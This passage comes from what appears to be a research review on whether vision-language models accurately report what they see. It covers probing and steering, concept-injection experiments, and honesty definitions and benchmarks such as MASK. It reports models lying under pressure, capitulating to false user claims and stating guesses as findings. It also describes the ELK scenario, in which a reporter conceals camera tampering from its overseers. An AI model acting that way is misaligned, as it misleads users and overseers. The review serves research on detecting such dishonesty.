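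The typical model also detected impossible questions about four times as readily as missing visual evidence. A question about the colour of a ball that doesn't exist contains a false premise, whereas a video that ends too soon looks normal up to its last frame. Reasoning didn't reliably help. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL abstained less often than the version without reasoning (29% compared with 38%), even though its written reasoning often contained doubts.

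Pramono and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is expression rather than perception. Their evidence comes mainly from probes of Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-Video-7B. A probe trained on one group of scenes distinguished answerable from unanswerable items in another group, with an area under the ROC curve of up to 0.91 in Qwen. In the same comparison, the area was still 0.87 when the researchers limited the unanswerable items to those Qwen had answered confidently.

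Of the models in the table, these three benefited least from the instruction. It made Qwen and Gemma more willing to abstain but worse at separating the two kinds of item. The probe results are also less reliable than they look, because the researchers used the test results to pick the best of Qwen's 37 layers for each comparison. Impossible questions are worded differently from ordinary ones, so a probe at one of the 37 layers could separate them by luck without detecting missing evidence. Choosing the layer in advance would prevent this. Scenes with a wall that hides nothing important would show whether the probe responds to the wall itself.

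Steering showed that the signal can affect abstention. Adding the "unanswerable" direction to Qwen's hidden states raised abstention on answerable items from 11% to 54% when the prompt included the instruction, but only from 0% to 1% with the ordinary prompt. Subtracting the direction on unanswerable items made Qwen abstain less. Both changes made the answers worse. A more useful test would be to add the direction on unanswerable items and see whether Qwen then abstained.

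### Telling seen objects from injected ones

A model might also report the right content but attribute it to the wrong source. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested this by injecting concepts into the hidden states of six VLMs. To get a direction for "airplane", they saved the hidden state after the request "Tell me about airplane" and subtracted the average hidden state for unrelated words. They added this direction to the hidden states at the positions where the model writes its answer.

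According to the prompt, an experimenter sometimes injects "thoughts" that are separate from the image. The model had to name the main object it saw, say whether it detected an injected thought, and name the thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection, named the right concept and did not list that concept as visible.

With a plain grey image, Gemma-3-27B succeeded for 34.7% of 150 concepts. It reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one (0.3%), and never when the researchers injected a random direction of the same strength. They had tuned the layer and strength on 50 of the concepts, but the success rate on the other 100 was almost as high (33.0%).

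Steering a model toward a word makes it more likely to use that word even if it detects nothing unusual. As a baseline, the researchers asked for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. The fourth and fifth columns of the table compare how often the models gave the exact word in each case.

| Model | Reported an injection | Success | Exact word, asked about thoughts | Exact word, baseline | Success with another object visible |
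|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 34.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 10.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 6.7% | 5.3% | Did not follow the prompt | 16.0% |

Only Gemma-3-27B clearly beat the baseline. Qwen3-VL-8B often reported an injection but could rarely name what was injected. InternVL reported an injection for all 150 pictures of objects when nothing had been injected, and it often named something associated with the object, such as "ripe" for an apple.

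Gemma's success also depended on the picture and the order of the questions. When the picture showed an unrelated object, its success rate fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. Asking about the injection before asking what was visible reduced the rate to zero. Adding a second direction that made "yes" more likely then raised it to 38.7%, so the concept was still available. Stronger injections made Gemma list the concept as a visible object more often.

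Injections at the visual tokens had a different effect. When the injected directions came from pictures of the concept, Gemma reported seeing the object in 46.7% of trials with a grey image, and never reported it as an injected thought. The visual tokens are the language model's only source of information about the picture, so a model that reports their altered content is describing its evidence accurately, even though that evidence is false, as in a hallucination.

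Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used the same kind of injection while Gemma wrote one-sentence captions for 108 photographs, each time injecting an object that was absent from the photograph. The object appeared in 87% of the captions with the injection and in none without it. Yet when they asked Gemma directly whether the object was in the image, "yes" answers rose only from 7% to between 12% and 19%, and injecting an unrelated concept had a similar effect. Because the injections are artificial, the 87% doesn't indicate how often models normally invent objects this way.

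### Access depends on the question

A model has access to a signal if its report changes with that signal while the prompt stays the same. By this standard, a model's access can vary with the type of report. Qwen3-VL-2B's choice of "too unclear" depends on the fog, while its stated confidence barely does. Gemma's captions depend on an injected object far more than its yes-or-no answers do. A model can therefore have a usable signal even when its reports about the signal's presence, strength or source are unreliable, and failing one question doesn't show that it lacks access to the signal.

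The opposite mistake is to trust every report from a model that has passed one test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B withheld answers according to the strength of its evidence, but this doesn't show that it would give an accurate number if asked how sure it was. Kumaran and colleagues' contrast task would be a good test of this because it has two possible answers and a known level of difficulty. Researchers could ask the model to rate its confidence on every trial, calculate the M-ratio of those ratings at each level of difficulty, and compare the ratings with |LD| for the same pictures.

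Qwen3-VL-2B's answer of "90%" in thick fog is close to a misreport, because it conflicts with information about visibility that the model uses when "too unclear" is an available answer. But the number varies so little that it may be a stock phrase, in which case the model isn't reporting its certainty.

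## When a wrong report is dishonest

A false report of a green light can mislead a driver whatever caused it. Whether the report is also dishonest depends on what the model believed, if anything, and on why its report differed from that belief.

### Saying what is true and saying what one believes

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties of an AI system. For every statement S:

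Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true

Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S

Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true

A system that is both honest and undeluded is always truthful. A model that calls a red light green is therefore either deluded, because it believes the light is green, or dishonest, because it says so without believing it. A system that has no beliefs and never says anything satisfies all three definitions, so researchers also need to measure how often a model gives an answer.

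Evans and colleagues want public standards to require truthfulness, because honesty alone is hard to check and easy to evade. Anyone at the junction can see whether the light is green, but a model's beliefs can't be looked up, and a developer could make a system too opaque for anyone to infer them. Training that rewards both honesty and certain false statements could also lead a model to believe those statements, which Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion.

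They also describe a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other employees know is false. The company has arguably lied, although the spokesperson has not. A VLM that encodes "red" in its visual tokens but "green" where the answer forms resembles this company.

"Truthful AI" proposes that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such. A use failure could break this standard whether or not the model believed that the light was red.

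### Testing honesty with a picture

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending someone else to accept it as true. Each of its 1,500 text examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. The researchers ask the model about the fact in three neutral prompts, and add two indirect questions if the fact has a yes-or-no answer. They treat consistent answers as the model's belief. A separate prompt then pressures the model to say something else, for example in a press statement.

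A statement that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie. An evasive answer does not, and neither does a false statement from a model without a consistent belief. In results for ten models from early 2025, lie rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the lower honesty, because larger models gave consistent answers more often and so had more beliefs they could contradict.

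The researchers also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements. Its answers agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases, which they take as support for calling the statements lies. But GPT-4o could have judged each statement afresh, so the agreement doesn't show that it registered a statement as false while writing it.

The same design could work with a photograph of a red light:

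1. Ask the model what colour the light is, in several separate conversations and with different wording.
2. Ask an indirect question, such as whether a driver should brake. Then recolour the lamp and check that both answers change.
3. Show the original photograph again and ask for a witness statement on behalf of a driver who will lose an insurance claim if the light was red.
4. Compare the statement with the answers from the first two steps.

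The recolouring is an addition to MASK. Without it, a model could answer consistently from its language prior and appear to have a belief about the picture. One kind of MASK example skips the belief questions because the prompt already contains the facts, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). Researchers can't skip those questions with a photograph, because the model may have failed to encode the lamp.

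The pressure must also give the model no new reason to change its belief. Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that mention new evidence, but many tests of VLMs have a user insist on the wrong answer, and a user's word is evidence. Suppose a model's evidence makes red 80% likely, and users are right 90% of the time. When a user says "green", the odds of red fall from 4 to 1 to

4 × (0.1/0.9) = 0.44 to 1

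and the probability of red falls to 31%. Saying "green" would then be honest, even though the light is red. The insurance claim gives the model a motive without telling it anything about the colour.

### When evidence counts as a belief

MASK infers beliefs from answers. A probe might seem more direct, but a photograph's pixels also contain the lamp's colour, and nobody thinks that a camera believes the light is red. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, explain the problem with a result from information theory. If each stage of a network receives only the output of the stage before it, then

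I(colour; pixels) ≥ I(colour; early layer) ≥ I(colour; late layer)

where I is the amount of information that a stage carries about the colour. Anything a probe can decode from a late layer is therefore also decodable from the pixels, given a powerful enough decoder. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". *Use and usability* (2026) compares such information to an encrypted file, which could be said to represent its contents only for someone with the key.

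Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue that being able to decode information from the brain doesn't show that the brain represents it. Using only linear probes helps but doesn't solve the problem. Ivanova and colleagues note that most steps between layers in language networks are nonlinear, so a network may use information that a linear probe misses. A linear probe can also find information that the network ignores. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives an example from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

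*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for treating a text model's internal representation as a belief. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The last column of the table applies the conditions to pictures.

| Condition | What it requires | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true where the model should know the answer | Decode "the light is red" from clear photographs of red and green lights |
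| Coherence | The beliefs are consistent with one another and survive rewording | Check that "the lamp is left of the sign" agrees with "the sign is right of the lamp" |
| Uniformity | The same decoding method works across subjects | Train a probe on true and false claims about lamps, then test it on claims about animals |
| Use | The model tends to rely on the representation as it would on a belief | Change the representation and see whether the advice to brake changes |

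No single condition is enough to identify belief. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that had identified true statements with more than 80% accuracy. When they added statements with "not", accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%. Coherence isn't enough either, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be as coherent as a representation of what is true. Uniformity is also uncertain, since Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence that language models represent truth differently for different kinds of statement.

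In an encoding failure, the model has no representation of a red light to which the conditions could apply. If moving traffic leads it to represent the light as green, and it relies on this representation in all its responses, it has a false belief and "green" is an honest mistake. If it has no stable representation of the colour, "green" is a guess, and the fault is that the model didn't present it as one.

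In a use failure, a probe can show that the model's internal evidence is accurate, but that evidence didn't shape the answer. The model may still hold a belief, because Herrmann and Levinstein require only that it *tends* to use the representation. Someone who knows that their office has moved may still walk to the old one out of habit. Similarly, a model that usually relies on colour evidence might believe that a banana is blue and still say "yellow". This answer is dishonest under Evans and colleagues' definition, but under Ren and colleagues' definition it is a lie only if the model intended to mislead. If the evidence never affects any response, there is little reason to say that the model holds a belief.

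A misreport is the kind of wrong report most likely to involve a belief, because the model uses the evidence in other responses. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that accurate beliefs would help a deceiver as well as a truth-teller, so a model's statement need not reveal what it believes. Still, if the model's advice to brake changes with the lamp's colour, that could come from a narrow link between red lamps and braking. The case for a belief is stronger if the model also names the colour correctly in neutral conversations, matches it to other red objects and rejects the claim that the lamp is green.

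### Whether dishonesty requires intent

The main argument for requiring intent is that people say false things for many innocent reasons. An actor speaks lines that he and the audience know are false, and a tired witness may say "left" instead of "right". Without an intent condition, a VLM that writes fiction about a photograph would count as lying. Ren and colleagues include intent in their definition, but they build it into their scenarios and don't test whether the model has it.

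Evans and colleagues object that it is unclear how to attribute beliefs or intentions to many AI systems, and that the harm of a lie doesn't depend on them. The objection is convincing for regulation, because a victim shouldn't have to prove what a model intended. It is less convincing for defining dishonesty, because experiments can provide evidence about intent. Researchers could tell the model in some conversations that the insurer has the photograph, and in others that the insurer has only the written statement. If the model misstates the colour only when the insurer can't check it, habit doesn't explain the misstatement, and the model is responding to its chance of being believed.

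Others may prefer a definition that refers only to behaviour. Evans and colleagues call a falsehood a lie if a system strategically selects it for its own benefit, with little or no regard for truth. More precisely, they count a system's falsehoods as lies if, across different circumstances, its statements would change with what benefits it but hardly with the facts. An experimenter can test this by showing the model red and green lights and varying which answer the prompt rewards.

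Honest observers also respond to incentives. When Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues penalised one type of error more heavily, people changed their judgements of line length, and nobody would call them liars. The penalty gave them a reason to favour one answer when unsure, but such a reason has little effect when the evidence is clear. Suppose the evidence separates red from green lights with a d′ of 5, and wrongly saying "red" is penalised nine times as heavily as wrongly saying "green". If both colours are equally common, the best criterion for saying "red" is (ln 9)/5, or 0.44, which still leads an observer to report 98% of red lights correctly. The penalty therefore can't explain why a model would call most of these red lights green.

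A user's insistence can change what a model believes or only what it says, and the final statement may be the same either way. A systematic change in a model's reports under incentives is therefore good evidence of dishonesty only if researchers also show that the model's belief stayed the same.

A model's report can be dishonest through indifference to truth, even without a hidden belief or a plan to deceive. A model that reports a fracture from an X-ray nobody sent would have given the same report whatever the bone looked like. Under MASK's definition, this isn't a lie if the model had no consistent belief, but the report still presents a guess as a finding, and a patient could act on it.

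Researchers can tell an incapable model from an indifferent one by checking whether the model could have expressed its ignorance. They need this check because neither model's answers follow the facts, so the two look alike. Qwen3-VL-2B, for example, usually chose "too unclear" in thick fog when it had that option, so inability doesn't excuse its high stated confidence there.

Indifference is worth treating as a separate fault from lying because it needs a different remedy. Better questions might reveal what a lying model believes, but an indifferent model may have no belief to reveal, so it needs to learn when to say that it doesn't know. The word "lie" is best reserved for cases with intent, but "dishonest" can also cover a model that reliably contradicts a demonstrated belief when it has an incentive to.

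### Claims about looking

"The banana is yellow" and "I can see in the image that the banana is yellow" make different claims. The second is about the model's input, so it is false if no image was sent, even if the banana is yellow. We can check this from a record of the request, without any theory of belief. Many of the invented descriptions that Asadi and colleagues collected in *Mirage* are false in this way if they claim to report something visible.

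A model that claims to see an image it never received is not necessarily dishonest, because "I can see" may be a stock phrase. But if the model reliably reports, when asked, whether it received an image, and still claims to see images that aren't there, it is misreporting.

A claim to see something is harder to judge when the user did send an image. If the image is black and the model simply answers "red", it hasn't claimed to see anything, even if it never says that the image is black. Most of the responses that readers checked in Hong and Quan's study didn't mention the black image. With an ordinary photograph, "I can see" also implies that the detail in question contributed to the answer, which may be false even when the answer is right.

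### Refusing questions that a picture can't answer

*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues) measures honesty by whether a model declines to answer. It tests 28 VLMs, including GPT-4o and o1, on 12,158 questions about 2,334 pictures. Each question needs context from outside the picture, contains a false premise, asks for a subjective opinion or refers vaguely to something like "the thing behind them". On average, the models refused 21.3% of the questions. Llama-3.2-90B refused most often (55.3%), and QVQ-72B, a model of similar size, refused least often (7.4%).

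These rates don't show how often the models would refuse unanswerable questions in general, because Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. Llama-3.2-90B and QVQ-72B were among the five.

The benchmark also doesn't measure a model's evidence or beliefs separately from its response, so a refusal rate can't show whether a model said something it didn't believe. In one example, a model reasons from the lack of English signs that a shop's customers are "more likely" to be locals, then answers "locals". Zhu and colleagues label this dishonest, but it could be a sincere inference. It also isn't obviously dishonest to answer whether a photograph evokes the interconnectedness of living things.

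Their tests with damaged pictures are more informative about indifference. Two kinds of visual noise lowered the refusal rates of five models by 1.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A model that took account of how well it could see should, if anything, have refused more often. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the remaining visual patterns gave the models a false impression of understanding, but they didn't test this by examining the hidden states.

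Training raised the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 28.9% to as much as 99.6%. Every question in the benchmark is unanswerable, so a model that always refused would score 100%. The trained models kept most of their accuracy on MMMU, a separate test of academic subjects, which suggests they had not simply stopped answering. Answerable questions about the same pictures would be a better control.

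### When text or a user contradicts the picture

*Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025) reports that multimodal models give in to misleading users more readily when the input is an image than when it is text. Later experiments differ in how much they show about what the models had registered before giving in.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, measured this using 499 pictures of strange scenes, each paired with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect. In one condition, the model received the picture and the sentence together. In another, it described the picture without seeing the sentence, and the researchers scored that description. In a third, it received the description, the question and the false sentence in a second call and gave a final answer. The table shows accuracy for four of their six models.

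| Model | Picture only | Picture and false text | Description without the text | Description, then false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 49.7% | 84.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 39.7% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 54.9% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 48.3% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.1's descriptions scored 42 percentage points higher on average than its joint answers, so the description must have scored higher for at least 42% of the pictures. The model could therefore often extract the right evidence and still give a wrong answer when the false text was present. This is behavioural evidence against an encoding failure, although the text might have changed how the model processed the picture.

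This result doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was lying, because the false sentence gave it a reason to change its belief and no clear motive to deceive. The effect also depended heavily on how the false sentences were worded. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the originals, and when GPT-4o rewrote them for 100 of the strange pictures, GPT-5.1's accuracy with picture and text was 68.0%. Five of the six models were more accurate with the false text than with the picture alone. The text may have pointed them to the relevant part of the scene, but the prompt with text also told them to give the picture priority, which could explain the improvement instead.

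*Talked Out of the Truth* comes closer to MASK. It tests five reasoning models on clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs involving social stereotypes. It keeps only the questions that a model first answers correctly without pressure, and a user then asserts a wrong answer in one of five ways. When the user's claim was in the same prompt as the question, models switched to the wrong answer at average rates ranging from 17.0% for Gemini 3 Flash to 59.6% for Mistral Small 4.

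A bare assertion changed 57.9% of answers on average, more than an appeal to authority (45.1%) or an expression of strong conviction (24.0%). If the models were sensibly weighing the user's testimony, an appeal to authority should have persuaded them more often than a bare assertion. However, they may have treated the bare assertion as a fact supplied with the question.

The only separate measure of evidence in *Talked Out of the Truth* is the model's answer and reasoning without pressure. A lucky guess can pass this test, especially on the pathology questions, where the wrong answer is the opposite of the right one. MASK's repeated and indirect questions would exclude more guesses.

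Under pressure, the models' written reasoning often changed along with their answers. When the researchers restored a model's original reasoning on the mathematical questions, 79.2% of the wrong answers became correct again. They conclude that the changed reasoning causes the wrong answer, but the original reasoning may simply give the model the right answer to copy. If their conclusion is right, many of these wrong answers are more like reasoning errors than concealment. Cases in which the reasoning stays correct and only the final answer changes are better candidates for dishonesty, and the study classifies them separately.

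*Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby et al., 2026) examined how often models gave in on moral judgements about pictures when a user disagreed without offering new evidence. On average, open models gave in 33.5% to 42.9% of the time and proprietary models 7.3% to 16.4%. These rates measure only behaviour. Models that corrected more of their errors after disagreement also introduced more new ones, which suggests that some models simply change their answers more readily, much as some observers have a lower criterion for saying yes.

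Among these experiments on conflicting text or users, only the chest X-ray study by Eldagla and colleagues measured the evidence inside the model. Besides the probe and the forced choice, they used steering to look for a hidden judgement. They added the average difference between mismatched and matched pairs to InternVL2-8B's hidden states at strengths from 0 to 20. The model never answered "contradicts". "Inconclusive" answers rose from 8.5% to 16.9%, and "supports" fell from 89.8% to 83.1%.

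This is only weak evidence against a concealed answer, because a direction that captures the conflict poorly would also fail to produce "contradicts". The researchers call their direction coarse. A biomedical image-matching system separated the pairs almost as well as the probe (an area under the ROC curve of 0.595 compared with 0.638), so the probe may have detected little more than general similarity between image and text.

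None of these experiments gives a model a motive to misdescribe a picture without also changing its reasons for what it believes about the picture. They show that VLMs often abandon correct answers, but not that the models still believed those answers when they gave the wrong ones.

### When nobody can check the scene

People can usually catch a false report about a traffic light by looking at the light. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider what happens when people can't check a report this way. In their thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequences whose predicted videos look good. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and make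 the camera show it still in place.

To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. The researchers therefore want to train a reporter, a part added to the network to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator converts the system's own representation of events into an answer. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. When the camera is compromised, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

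If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator fits those answers better than an honest reporter does, because it reproduces the mistakes. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a strategy for telling the two apart using pairs of situations with identical videos, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The strategy rewards reporters that are sensitive to the difference, and the human simulator gives the same answer in both. Sensitivity alone isn't enough, because a reporter that always said the opposite of the truth would be just as sensitive.

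A VLM usually sees only the picture, so it has no comparable knowledge of events off camera. But it may register details that people miss. Suppose the radiologists who label a model's training X-rays overlook a certain kind of faint shadow. The model might learn to encode the shadow because it helps to predict something else, such as the patient's age, and still learn to report "normal", as the radiologists would.

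Such a model could pass a visual version of MASK. It would output "normal" both in every neutral conversation and under pressure, so its statements would never contradict the belief inferred from its answers. Checking its accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem if the same radiologists supplied the reference answers. To detect it, researchers would need to find the shadow in the model's hidden states, show that it affects other responses, and show that the diagnosis doesn't depend on it.
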